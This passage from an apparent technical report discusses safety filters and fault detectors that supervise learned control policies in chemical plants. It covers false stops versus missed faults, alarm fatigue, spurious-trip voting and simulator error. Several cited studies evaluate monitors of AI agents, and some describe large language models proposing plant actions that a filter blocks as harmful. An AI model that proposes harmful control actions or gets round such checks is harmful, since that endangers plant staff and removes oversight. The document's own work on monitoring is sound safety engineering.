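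Statistical conditions are harder to use with a learned policy, because running the plant better than the old controller did may require combinations of process values that the old records don't contain. A condition based on those records could stop the policy even when it is improving the plant's operation. A large distance from the recorded data is therefore better used as a warning, at least until the plant has collected normal data under the policy.

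### Forecasts that do not come true

In the filling tank, the clearest sign of the stuck valve was a level 6 cm above the earlier forecast. The corresponding condition is

|y(t) − ŷ(t)| > c·σ,

where y is the measurement, ŷ is the value the simulator predicted for this moment, σ is the typical forecast error in normal running, and c is a chosen multiple, often about 3. It catches stuck valves, leaks and faulty sensors even when every value is far from its limit.

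A learned model can make the prediction instead of a full simulator. The Liaison Council describes a project by Chiyoda and Seibu Oil in which such a model uses the other measurements to predict what one sensor should read, as a basis for judging whether something is abnormal.

This test can miss a fault if the controller realigns its simulator at every step. For example, when a steam valve sticks, the simulator may be adjusted to match the plant by assuming a dirtier heat exchanger. Engineers should therefore also monitor the estimated amount of dirt, which would increase implausibly fast in this case.

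The plant's control loops can also hide a fault. When the pressure of a feed drops, a loop opens the feed valve further and restores the flow. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) diagnoses such faults from changes in the effects of valve commands. It identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 evaluations of a simulated pressure loss, and in all 249 for a faulty cooling valve. Each diagnosis used 19.2 hours of predictions, which is fast enough for maintenance but far too slow for stopping a policy. Meanwhile, compensating for the fault leaves the loop less room to respond to the next disturbance, because a valve that is already 95% open can open only slightly further.

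Whether the plant or the simulator is at fault, a large gap gives the filter less reason to trust its next forecast.

### States the policy was not trained on

A policy can fail in a healthy plant with an accurate simulator if it meets a state that its training never covered. According to the Liaison Council, the ENEOS and Preferred Networks project explicitly requires its system to indicate whether the plant is within the range it was trained on, and to output "this is an unknown field" if it is not. The developers must also limit how often the system classifies an unknown state as known. The project's learned component is trained on historical data instead of by reinforcement learning, but the requirement suits any learned policy. It is particularly important in this project because the output goes directly to the plant.

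The easiest test checks whether each measurement lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. It would accept the heater's unusual pair of values, because each is within its own range. Better tests measure the distance to the nearest training states or check whether several trained policies disagree.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *A Reliability Quantification Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Control*, train two extra neural networks for this purpose. The networks start out identical. One, the reference, never changes. Training changes the other, the evaluator, so that its output differs from the reference as much as possible in states the policy has visited, and as little as possible in randomly generated states. The reliability of the policy in state s is

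z / (1 + z), where z = |reference(s) − evaluator(s)|.

Yoshioka and Hashimoto's reliability measure is 0 in every state before training and approaches 1 in familiar states, so engineers can set a threshold. An earlier method, random network distillation, lacked this fixed scale and could give low uncertainty even for an untrained policy. Yoshioka and Hashimoto tested their measure on a simulated object that had to reach a target from a range of starting points. Reliability was high within that range, and switching between several trained policies according to their reliability improved performance.

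The task was very simple, and the score measures only how familiar a state is from training. A state can therefore be familiar even if the training simulator modeled it incorrectly.

The response to an unfamiliar state can also be gradual. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024) blends the policy with a safe controller and gives the safe controller more weight in less-explored states. One of its test cases is a simulated chemical reactor with limits on temperature and concentrations.

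### Dangers registered in advance

Operating records rarely include dangerous states, so Kanokogi and Takami have people register them. Each registered condition is a range of values for one sensor or a combination of ranges for several. Their device uses these conditions in training, but a filter could also use them at runtime and intervene when predicted sensor values meet one.

A region can describe dangers that a single limit cannot. Methane burns in air at concentrations between roughly 5% and 15%, so a vessel can be safe at 2% and at 30% but not at 10%. An upper limit of 5% would reject the safe state at 30%. The filter would also have to check that the route between the two safe states avoids the dangerous range.

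Kanokogi and Takami also allow qualitative signs from maintenance records, such as a photograph or a recording of an unusual noise. These are harder to use in a forecast, because a process simulator predicts temperatures and flows but not the sound of a worn bearing. The list also contains only what someone has thought of, so it has the same gaps as the HAZOP it is based on.

### How well do detectors work?

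The usual test for fault detectors is the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and its 52 variables are recorded every three minutes. Each standard test run lasts 48 hours, and one of about 20 faults begins after eight hours. *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring* (2025) defines the two main scores: the detection rate is the share of faulty samples that the method flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of normal samples that it flags.

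Zhang compared eight methods on 21 faults. The table shows some of the results for a plain autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce normal measurements) and for Zhang's method, which also learns which variables influence which others.

| Fault | Plain autoencoder: detection | Zhang's method: detection | Zhang's method: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of a feed | 100% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
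| 14: reactor cooling valve sticks | 100% | 99.9% | 3.2% |
| 13: reaction speed drifts | 95.4% | 95.8% | 4.5% |
| 5: condenser cooling water changes temperature | 37.4% | 99.9% | 7.1% |
| 10: feed temperature varies randomly | 50.9% | 88.0% | 1.9% |
| 15: condenser cooling valve sticks | 9.1% | 21.9% | 4.5% |
| 3: another feed changes temperature | 6.5% | 17.9% | 12.9% |
| 9: that feed's temperature varies randomly | 7.9% | 16.8% | 5.1% |
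| Average of all 21 | 68.6% | 82.2% | 5.9% |

Faults 3, 9 and 15 remain hard to detect. For fault 3, Zhang's method flagged 17.9% of the samples after the fault and 12.9% of those before it, so an alarm is almost no evidence that the fault has occurred. Ammar Khodja and colleagues note that most studies leave these three faults out. Their own detector scored 0.50 on fault 3, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

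Their detector averaged 0.77 over 20 faults and did worst on sudden, lasting changes. It scored only 0.52 on fault 4, a change in the reactor's cooling-water temperature, while Zhang's method flagged 99.9% of that fault's samples. This is probably because they subtract each variable's recent average before the analysis, which removes a steady shift. A small choice in preparing the data can therefore leave a detector almost unable to detect a whole class of faults.

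The detection rate also limits how late the first alarm could have come. Each run has 800 faulty samples, and Zhang's method missed one of them for the lost feed, so the first alarm came within about three minutes. For the drifting reaction it missed 34, so the first alarm could have taken up to 1.7 hours. Slow drifts are hard to detect early because they have almost no effect at first. *Causality-informed Anomaly Detection in Partially Observable Sensor Networks* (2025) scores methods directly on average delay, which is more useful for designing a filter.

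False alarms are a bigger obstacle. At 480 samples a day, a false alarm rate of 5.9% means about 28 false alarms daily. The method with the lowest rate, 1.2%, would still produce about six a day, and it detected only 70% of faulty samples. Zhang set the limits at a 1% significance level using 48 hours of normal data, but the false alarm rate on new data was well above that.

Results will probably be worse on a real plant than in simulation. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared detectors on a simulated process and a real one, using deliberately caused disturbances. Detectors that did relatively well on one tended to do so on the other, but detection rates differed between the two, and neural networks had the lowest rates on the real plant.

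### Waiting for confirmation

A persistence rule reduces false alarms by requiring several breaches in a row. If each normal sample has a 5.9% chance of a breach and the errors are independent, requiring three in a row reduces false alarms from 28 a day to about one every 11 days.

The errors are often not independent. Zhang's residual statistic sums the errors over the last five samples, so one bad reading affects five consecutive values and can satisfy a three-in-a-row rule by itself. For that statistic, the rule would need at least six breaches, which means 15 minutes of extra waiting. Several breaches within one forecast don't count as confirmation either, since they all come from the same starting measurement.

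Requiring persistence also delays the response to real faults. If a fault causes a breach at 60% of checks, a single-breach rule reacts after fewer than two checks on average, while a three-in-a-row rule takes nine. Requiring three breaches out of the last five checks is a good compromise, with a 68% chance of reacting within five checks, against 39% for three in a row.

The waiting time adds to the handover time, so the filter needs a larger margin. In the reactor that trips at 110 °C, with a check every minute, the temperature can rise another 3 °C while the filter waits for two further breaches, so the threshold without a forecast drops from 103 to 100 °C. A filter can avoid part of this drop by using two thresholds, waiting for confirmation at the lower one and acting at once at the higher one.

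### A faulty plant and a harmful action

Fault detection uses measurements up to the present to check whether the plant is behaving normally, while a safety filter predicts whether the policy's next action would cause harm. A healthy plant can receive a harmful command, such as opening a steam valve far too wide, and a fault detector will not detect a problem until the damage has begun. A plant with a broken spare pump is faulty, but the policy's next action may still be safe.

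In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) tested ways of checking proposed actions in a simulated reactor and distillation column. They used 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which ended in a plant shutdown if nobody intervened. Large language models diagnosed the faults and proposed actions, and several kinds of checker decided whether to allow each action. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that an agent can identify the fault correctly and still propose an action that makes the plant shut down sooner.

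With the smallest language model, 13 scenarios ended in a shutdown when the only check was whether the plant could carry out the actions. Fixed rules about evidence, authority and operating procedures reduced this to seven. A second language model acting as judge raised it to 15, so adding a poor check can make outcomes worse. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action tested could prevent the shutdown. A filter that only rejects harmful actions cannot help there, but detecting the fault earlier might.

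The two tests work best together when the fault detector changes the forecast. If the detector finds that a cooling valve is stuck at 40%, the simulator should hold that valve at 40% when it tests the next action. If the detector finds a fault but cannot identify it, the filter can widen its margins, warn the operator, and stop the policy only if the forecast also shows harm or becomes too unreliable to use.

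This combination can miss a fault that leaves no trace in the measurements. A sticking condenser valve, one of the three hard faults, does little harm while the plant is steady, but becomes dangerous when the policy raises production and relies on the valve to open. A filter could require a small test movement of the valve first, and allow the increase only if the plant responds as the simulator predicts.

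## How should false stops be weighed against missed faults?

The right balance between false stops and missed faults depends on the consequences of each and on how rarely the plant is in real danger. A filter could avoid every false stop by never acting, or every missed fault by permanently disconnecting the policy, but any useful filter will make both kinds of error.

### Four outcomes of a check

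| | The plant would have left its limits | The plant would have stayed within them |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the policy | Justified stop | False stop |
| The filter passes the action | Missed fault | Correct pass |

A stop that comes too late to keep the plant within its limits also counts as a missed fault. The columns describe what would have happened if the policy had stayed in control, which engineers can only estimate after a stop. Only the idealised filter in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* avoids both false stops and missed faults.

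Engineers can shift a real filter's errors between false stops and missed faults by changing its threshold, horizon or persistence rule. In a reactor that must stay below 110 °C, a filter that acts at a predicted 104 °C instead of 108 °C catches some faults that the simulator underestimates, but it also stops the policy when the temperature would have levelled off at 106 °C. A longer horizon has a similar effect, as in the filling tank, where the 12-minute forecast stopped the policy at once. In a predictive filter, however, a longer horizon reduces interventions. A persistence rule shifts errors towards missed faults because it makes some justified stops come too late.

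The data used to set the threshold also affect the balance between false stops and missed faults. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a robot will fail at its task and keeps adjusting its threshold during use. When it adjusted the threshold only after successful runs, it raised false alarms in 8.2% of successful runs and flagged 94.1% of failing ones. When it adjusted after every run, false alarms fell to 0.5%, but it flagged only 29.4% of failing runs. Including the failing runs probably raised the score that counted as normal. A plant that recalibrates its filter on recent data should therefore leave out the faulty periods.

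### The ROC curve and the delay it leaves out

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Suppose the reactor's predicted peak temperature averages 100 °C at safe checks and 109 °C at dangerous ones, with a standard deviation of 3 °C in both cases. If the predictions follow normal distributions, four points on the curve are:

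| The filter acts at a predicted | Dangerous checks caught | Safe checks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 103 °C | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 106 °C | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 109 °C | 50% | 0.13% |
| 111.2 °C | 23% | 0.01% |

For plant use, the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate is more informative than the area under the curve, which researchers often use as a summary. The area is the chance that a random dangerous check gets a higher prediction than a random safe one. Here it is 0.98, where 1 is perfect, but a plant that can accept only one false alarm in 10,000 checks has to use the last row, where the filter catches less than a quarter of dangerous checks.

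*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) reports results at two alarm thresholds for a monitor of AI agents that write software. At the strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. At the looser one, it caught 85.2% of failures, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. The paper recommends the strict threshold for automatic resets, where false alarms are harmful, and the looser one for alerting a person.

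The ROC curve also doesn't show how early a filter detects a fault. Two filters can have identical curves even if one detects a fault 15 minutes before the trip and the other detects it only one minute before. If the backup controller needs four minutes to take effect, the second filter's detections come too late. An evaluation therefore needs a separate measure of delay, such as the share of faults caught at least four minutes before the trip.

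In robot studies, these measures can diverge widely. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for robots controlled by models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One monitor was good at ranking failures above successes, but its false-alarm rate was 26.5% when its threshold had been set for 5%. Another had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but acting on its alarms still did more harm than good, by the study's estimate. In one group of tests, an alarm at a random moment would have come too late for about 73% of the failures that an earlier intervention could have prevented.

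In 48% of failing runs on one set of tasks, the monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* raised an alarm before the shortest successful run would have ended, compared with 39% for a version with a fixed threshold. The paper counts these alarms as early, but some may come after the failure has become unavoidable. In a plant, an alarm should count as early only if it leaves time for a stop to work.

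### Putting a price on each error

Let p be the probability that the plant will leave its limits unless the filter stops the policy now. Let C_false be the cost of a needless stop, and C_miss the loss that a timely stop avoids, after subtracting the cost of the stop itself. Passing the action has an expected cost of p · C_miss, while stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. Stopping is cheaper when

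p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

Suppose the avoidable loss is 500,000. If a PID loop can take over at a cost of 1,000 in lost efficiency, stopping the policy is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds 1,000 / 501,000, or about 0.2%. If stopping the policy shuts down the plant at a cost of 200,000, the threshold rises to 200,000 / 700,000, or about 29%. A fault probability between these thresholds justifies switching to the PID loop but not shutting down the plant. These figures are illustrative, but any plant with a cheap replacement for its policy will see a similar gap.

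Each threshold corresponds to a safety margin below 110 °C. If the simulator's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a 0.2% chance of passing 110 °C corresponds to a predicted peak of 104.2 °C, and a 29% chance to 108.9 °C. Extreme forecast errors are often more common in practice than under a normal distribution, so the margin for the 0.2% threshold should probably be wider.

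A probability as low as 0.2% is hard to measure. If the filter estimates it by running 500 simulations with random disturbances, there is a 37% chance that none shows the danger. The estimate also leaves out anything the simulator cannot represent.

The word "now" in the definition of p matters because most checks are not the last chance to act. If the filter can wait a minute and still stop the policy in time, p is close to zero, even when the forecast looks bad. Waiting also gives the filter another measurement. Under the cost rule, the filter should therefore intervene only at the last recoverable step, as in model predictive shielding. In practice it has to act somewhat earlier, because neither the simulator nor the backup controller is perfectly reliable.

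### Why most stops will be false

A filter that checks once a minute makes 525,600 checks a year. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm at each check, which is far better than the 1.2% of the least alarm-prone detector in Zhang's comparison. It would still make about 53 false stops a year. If the plant has two dangerous episodes a year and the filter catches 95% of them, it makes 1.9 justified stops. The justified share of all stops is

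1.9 / (1.9 + 52.6) ≈ 3.5%.

More than 96% of the filter's stops are false, even though it catches nearly every fault and is right at almost every check. This happens because the plant is safe at the vast majority of checks.

Such a filter can still be worth having. If each false stop costs 1,000, they cost about 53,000 a year in total, while justified stops save 950,000. If every stop instead shut down the plant at a cost of 200,000, the false stops would cost 10.5 million a year, and the chance of a false alarm would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000 per check for the filter to break even.

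The same arithmetic can make a weak monitor look good where failures are common, so precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, the main version of the monitor for software agents had a precision of 86% but a lift of only 1.02, which means that failures were barely more common among the runs it flagged than among all runs.

Requiring two breaches in a row before a stop reduces false stops, but by less than it would if false alarms were independent. With independent alarms, the chance of two in succession would be 1 in 100 million, and the plant would have one false stop in about 190 years. However, the cause of a false alarm can persist from one check to the next. A biased sensor is still biased a minute later, and an unusual feedstock can make the simulator's predictions wrong all afternoon. If three in ten of the 53 false alarms a year persist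 to the next check, the plant still has about 16 false stops a year, some 3,000 times as many as with independent alarms. About 11% of stops would then be justified, provided the extra minute of waiting lets no fault through.

The 95% detection rate is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a filter catches at least 95% of dangerous episodes, engineers would have to see it catch 59 in a row. At two episodes a year, that would take about 30 years. They have to rely on simulated faults, so the estimate of missed faults is usually less certain than the count of false stops.

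### How safety systems limit spurious trips

Engineers who design safety instrumented systems have faced this trade-off for decades. They call a shutdown without a real cause a *spurious trip*. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that most of these systems also shut the process down when a component fails or loses power, which makes them prone to interrupting normal operation. A filter that stops the policy whenever a sensor reading is missing or the simulator runs out of time is prone to false stops for the same reason.

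Ye (2020) writes in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that the process-industry safety standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each safety function. Ye adds that engineers often overlook this requirement because they focus on the probability that the function will fail when needed.

The usual way to control both errors is voting. With *one-out-of-two* voting, either of two sensors can trip the plant. With *two-out-of-two*, both must agree, and with *two-out-of-three*, any two of three must agree. For two-out-of-three voting, Ye gives the spurious trip rate as

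6(1 − β)² λ² · MDT + βλ,

where λ is the rate at which one sensor causes a spurious trip, MDT is the average time to repair it, and β is the share of failures that affect all the sensors at once. The first term covers a second sensor failing independently during the repair of the first. The second covers common causes, such as a wrong calibration applied to all three.

The next table applies Ye's formulas to invented figures. Each sensor causes a spurious trip once in 20 years and takes a day to repair. It also develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 50 years, and engineers test for such faults once a year. β is 5% for both kinds of failure.

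| Voting | One spurious trip in | Sensors fail when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 20 years | 1 time in 100 |
| One-out-of-two | 10 years | 1 time in 1,600 |
| Two-out-of-two | 400 years | 1 time in 50 |
| Two-out-of-three | 400 years | 1 time in 1,200 |

Two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles the chance of missing a fault compared with a single sensor. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* warns that some managers prefer it because it is cheaper and trips less often. Two-out-of-three voting has fewer spurious trips and misses fewer faults than a single sensor, and *What Is the Real Risk Reduction for 3 Sensors* (2021) reports that many plants have moved to it to reduce spurious trips.

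Common-cause failures account for almost all the spurious trips that remain with two-out-of-three voting. Without them, there would be one spurious trip about every 24,000 years instead of every 400. Voting among three simulators would help much less than voting among sensors, because simulators fitted to the same plant data share many of their errors. If they shared 30% of their false alarms, the plant with 53 false stops a year would still have at least 16. Engineers could reduce the overlap by combining different kinds of models, such as a physical simulator, a linear model and a neural network, but all three would still be wrong if they read the same faulty sensor.

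### What operators do after many false alarms

Targets for alarms are less strict, because an alarm takes up only an operator's attention. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) collects targets from the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682 and from EEMUA 191, an industry guide.

| Measure, per operator console | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
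| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Time spent in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Alarms left standing for a day or so | Under 5 (ISA) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, is based on the assumption that an operator needs ten minutes to assess the problem, act and see the measurement recover. Emerson, a maker of control systems, gives looser example figures, with a target below 288 alarms a day and action required above 432.

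Against these limits, 53 false stops a year add a negligible load. But if a fault detector based on Zhang's method warned the operator, the 28 false alarms a day calculated earlier would use up a fifth of the daily allowance, and a plant would need several such detectors to cover all its units.

Real plants can have far more alarms than the targets allow. At Romania's Petromidia refinery, operators routinely faced alarm floods, and some alarms were permanently active in normal operation. *Emerson helps Romania’s largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026), a Hydrocarbon Processing article that promotes the software used, reports that the refinery has since come within the EEMUA 191 recommendations.

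Operators who see many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2017) describes a 2010 accident at a West Virginia plant in which a safety disc on a reactor burst and released methyl chloride, a toxic and flammable gas. The alarm worked, but the operators assumed it was false because the device had a history of reporting bursts when the disc was intact. They didn't know that the plant had upgraded the device. If a filter performs badly in its first months, operators could likewise distrust it long after engineers have fixed it.

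Hospitals provide evidence on a larger scale. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant, and reports that staff respond slowly to alarms, silence them or disable them. Psychologists call this response the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the false alarms mainly to a fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event.

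The evidence is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports an experiment in which participants ignored the warnings whether their reliability was high or low. Some earlier simulator studies also found that drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. No study establishes a safe number of false stops for a learned policy.

Unlike an alarm, a filter acts without the operator's cooperation, but operators can reconnect the policy without investigating or ask for the filter to be switched off. Ye lists temporary or permanent bypassing among the effects of frequent spurious trips. In the example where 3.5% of stops are justified, operators see about 28 false stops for each real one. If this leads them to leave the filter off for one month a year, the plant loses about 79,000 in expected protection, more than the 53,000 direct cost of the false stops.

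Explaining each stop may help. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says every alarm should be relevant, have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. A filter could meet these criteria by displaying the limit the simulator predicts the plant will break, the predicted time, and the controller that has taken over.

### How often do published filters intervene?

A filter's violation rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how much the filter intervened. One measure is the *intervention rate*, which *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) defines as the share of visited states in which the policy proposes an action outside the allowed set. A high rate doesn't show whether the policy is proposing unsafe actions or the filter is blocking safe ones.

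Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, report both violations and the size of the corrections for a simulation of four connected water tanks. They added random noise to a conventional controller's commands to make it unsafe.

| Filter | Steps outside the limits | Total correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | – |
| Predictive filter with a plant model | 0% | 4.0 |
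| Neural network trained as a filter | 0% | 38.4 |
| Yin and colleagues' learned optimiser | 0% | 15.5 |

All three filters were equally safe, but the neural network changed the commands almost ten times as much as the predictive filter. In a plant, most of that extra correction would reduce production.

The predictive filter did well here because its model was accurate. In a second test, where a cart had to balance a pole, the filter used a simplified linear model of the motion. At one noise level, the cart broke its limits in 68% of steps with this filter, 23% with no filter, and 0% with the learned optimiser. A filter can therefore intervene heavily and still make the system less safe.

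Making the smallest correction at each step can also lead to larger corrections on average. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026) compares three predictive filters on a simulated industrial loader that has to drive around obstacles. One filter minimized only the change to the next command, as Wabersich and Zeilinger's does. With this filter, the loader's commands switched back and forth in front of the first obstacle, and the loader never got past it. The filter changed the speed command by an average of 1.3 m/s, against 0.01 and 0.02 m/s for the two filters that compared whole plans. Of those two, one kept the loader at least 1.59 m from the obstacles and finished in 177 seconds, while the other kept it at least 1.08 m away and finished in 137 seconds.

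*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes the case closest to a chemical plant. A large language model set the purity targets of a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Before each change, a filter simulated the next 30 minutes and checked the forecast against nine limits. If the forecast broke one, the filter kept the last target it had accepted. The filter blocked none of 120 proposals at the column's normal operating point, 23 of 120 at a second point, and 25 of 120 at a third. The worst accumulated control error fell from 11.5 to 0.8 at the second point and from 9.5 to 0.6 at the third.

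In a larger set of runs, the filter intervened 590 times. In 534 of these, the required product purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even normal operation could trigger the filter. Rosenthal also counts 318 corrections of harmful proposals, which overlap with the 534. Before Rosenthal added a small tolerance, the filter even rejected starting states because of rounding errors of about one part in 100 million. Plants usually make the most money when they run close to a limit, so they are likely to have the same problem. Moving the target slightly away from the limit might prevent more false interventions than a better simulator would.

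A reported violation rate of zero may cover only some of the limits. Across six control tasks, *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no violations of the limits its filter covered. On two drone tasks, however, the drone broke other limits in 6.3% and 12.6% of steps.

A filter can also hide a poor policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Earns the Safety?*, measured predicted violations of temperature limits in simulated buildings before and after two safety layers had changed each command. The average violation fell from 0.736 to 0.302 for a simple rule-based controller but rose for all six learned policies. One cause may be the second layer, which kept commands within the range of past operation and did not check the temperature. Training one of the neural networks to rely less on the safety layers cut the total correction from 0.59 to 0.23, but the violation after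 filtering rose from 0.050 to 0.159. Fewer interventions are therefore an improvement only if violations don't increase.

If interventions are brief and rare, they cost little performance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives an upper bound on the loss,

ηΔ / (1 − γ),

where η is the probability of an intervention at each step, Δ is the most reward that one changed action can cost, and γ is the discount factor. With η = 1%, Δ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 1, out of a possible total of 100 if rewards range from 0 to 1. The bound suits blocking and correcting. The cost of a stop depends more on how soon someone reconnects the policy.

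### How cautious should the filter be?

The case for accepting false stops is strong when they cost little, since a missed fault can injure people. Plant staff under pressure also tend to keep units running too long. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists attempts to keep a unit running when it should have been shut down among the failings behind the 1994 accident.

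The same accident also supports the opposing argument. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, and several operators had failed for hours to notice a vessel filling with liquid. A filter that hands control to operators during so many alarms gives them another task when they are least able to handle it. Ye adds that every needless trip requires an investigation and a restart, which create more opportunities for human error.

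The cost rule can include this risk. Suppose each stop has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, perhaps because the backup controller starts with the wrong valve position. If the accident would cost 50 million, this risk adds 5,000 to the 1,000 that a stop already costs, and the threshold for stopping rises from 0.002% to 0.012%. The threshold cannot fall below about 0.01%, however large the possible loss, because at lower probabilities stopping is more likely to cause an accident than letting the policy continue.

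This limits how cautious the filter should be, but most plants are far from that limit. Handing control to a well-tested PID loop should rarely cause an accident, so the filter can stop the policy on fairly weak evidence. Shutting down the plant is expensive and brings the risks of starting it up again, so it needs much stronger evidence. It seems best to let the filter stop the policy and leave shutdowns to the safety instrumented system and the operators.

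Disabling the filter where it causes too many false interventions is a poor remedy. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for insulin dosing in simulated diabetes patients. The shield overreacted when blood glucose was between 60 and 80 mg/dL, so the designers disabled it in that range and relied on the policy. But glucose below 70 is already too low, and the shield's emergency rule starts only below 60, which leaves the patient unprotected by the shield between 60 and 70. The plant equivalent would be to disable the filter between the alarm threshold and the trip threshold.

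A graded response is safer than an all-or-nothing one. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most filters intervene either fully or not at all, and that researchers have paid little attention to the intervention rule. Under the cost rule, each response should have its own threshold: a small correction at a very low probability of harm, a stop at a higher one, and a shutdown request only when harm is likely. The thresholds can also vary with conditions, as with Gerold and Lucia's adaptive safety parameter or adaptive conformal filtering, which adjusts the margin based on recent forecast errors.

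Before connecting the policy, the plant should set separate limits for false stops and missed faults, as the Japanese guidelines do, because a single accuracy figure can hide either one. With the figures used here, a limit of one false stop a week would be reasonable when the filter hands control to PID. If operators start to bypass the filter at that rate, the limit is too high, even if it satisfies the cost rule.

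## What happens when the simulator is wrong?

No simulator matches a working plant exactly, so a filter will make some false stops and miss some faults however well its thresholds are chosen. Engineers can allow for this model mismatch in several ways, but each relies on an assumption about the size or behaviour of the error that may not hold in a real plant.

### Where the errors come from

| Source | Example | Effect on the forecast |
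|---|---|---|
| Fouling and ageing | Dirt builds up in a heat exchanger, or a catalyst loses activity | An error in the same direction every time, growing over weeks or months |
| Feed change | A refinery switches to a different crude oil | A sudden error that lasts until the simulator is updated |
| Unmeasured disturbance | Heavy rain cools a distillation column | An error that comes and goes with no direct measurement of its cause |
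| Sensor fault | A level gauge reads 2 cm low | Every forecast starts from the wrong value |
| Wrong hidden state | A reactor holds more unreacted monomer than the simulator assumes | Little error at first, then a large one when the reaction accelerates |
| Operation outside the fitted data | The policy tries a combination of flows that no record contains | An error of unknown size |

Realigning the simulator with the plant before each forecast removes some of these errors, but only after they appear in the measurements. It helps least when the plant operates outside the data used to fit the simulator. This is the biggest concern with a learned policy, because old records rarely cover the policy's new operating points or states near the limits.

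### How an error grows with the horizon

The simulator of the filling tank described earlier assumes an inflow of 0.20 m³/min into a cross-section of 2 m². If the real inflow is 10% higher, the level rises by an extra 0.02 / 2 = 0.01 m every minute. The forecast is 0.04 m too low after 4 minutes and 0.12 m too low after 12.

Suppose the level is 2.4 m and the policy proposes an outflow of 0.14 m³/min. The 12-minute forecast is 2.76 m, just below the limit of 2.8 m, but the real level would reach 2.88 m. To keep the real level below 2.8 m for the full 12 minutes, engineers have to tighten the limit on the forecast to 2.8 − 0.12 = 2.68 m. For a forecast k minutes ahead, the tightened limit is

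2.8 − 0.01k − e,

where e allows for the gauge's error, which stays the same however far ahead the filter looks.

In other processes the error can shrink or grow exponentially. Reactor A, one of the two hypothetical reactors compared earlier, corrects small temperature deviations by itself, so a 1 °C error in the starting temperature shrinks to 0.4 °C after 15 minutes. Reactor B is unstable, so the same error grows to 1.8 °C after 15 minutes and about 10 °C after an hour. A one-hour forecast for reactor B is therefore of little use even if the simulator's equations are perfect.

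The tank does not always need the full 12 cm of tightening, because the filter measures the level again every minute. Suppose the simulator predicts a steady level while the real one rises by 1 cm a minute. A filter with no tightening stops the policy when the measured level reaches 2.8 m. With up to a minute between checks and a three-minute handover, the level peaks at 2.84 m, so tightening the limit by 4 cm would be enough. A predictive filter needs the full 12 cm because it may have to follow a stored plan to its end without finding a new one.

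Tightening the limit for the worst case assumes that engineers know the largest possible error. If the inflow can be 25% too high instead of 10%, the 12-minute allowance grows from 0.12 to 0.30 m, and the policy can't use that part of the tank.

### Learning how wrong the model might be

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a standard deviation with each prediction. The standard deviation is larger where the model has little similar data, so a filter can keep a narrow margin in familiar conditions and a wide one elsewhere.

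Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, add this uncertainty to model predictive shielding. Their shield starts from the measured state, with an allowance for sensor noise, and simulates the policy's action followed by the backup controller. Instead of a single state, it predicts an average state μ and a covariance Σ, which describes the uncertainty, at each step. The whole predicted range has to stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. For an upper limit bᵢ on variable i, the condition is

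μᵢ + z√Σᵢᵢ ≤ bᵢ.

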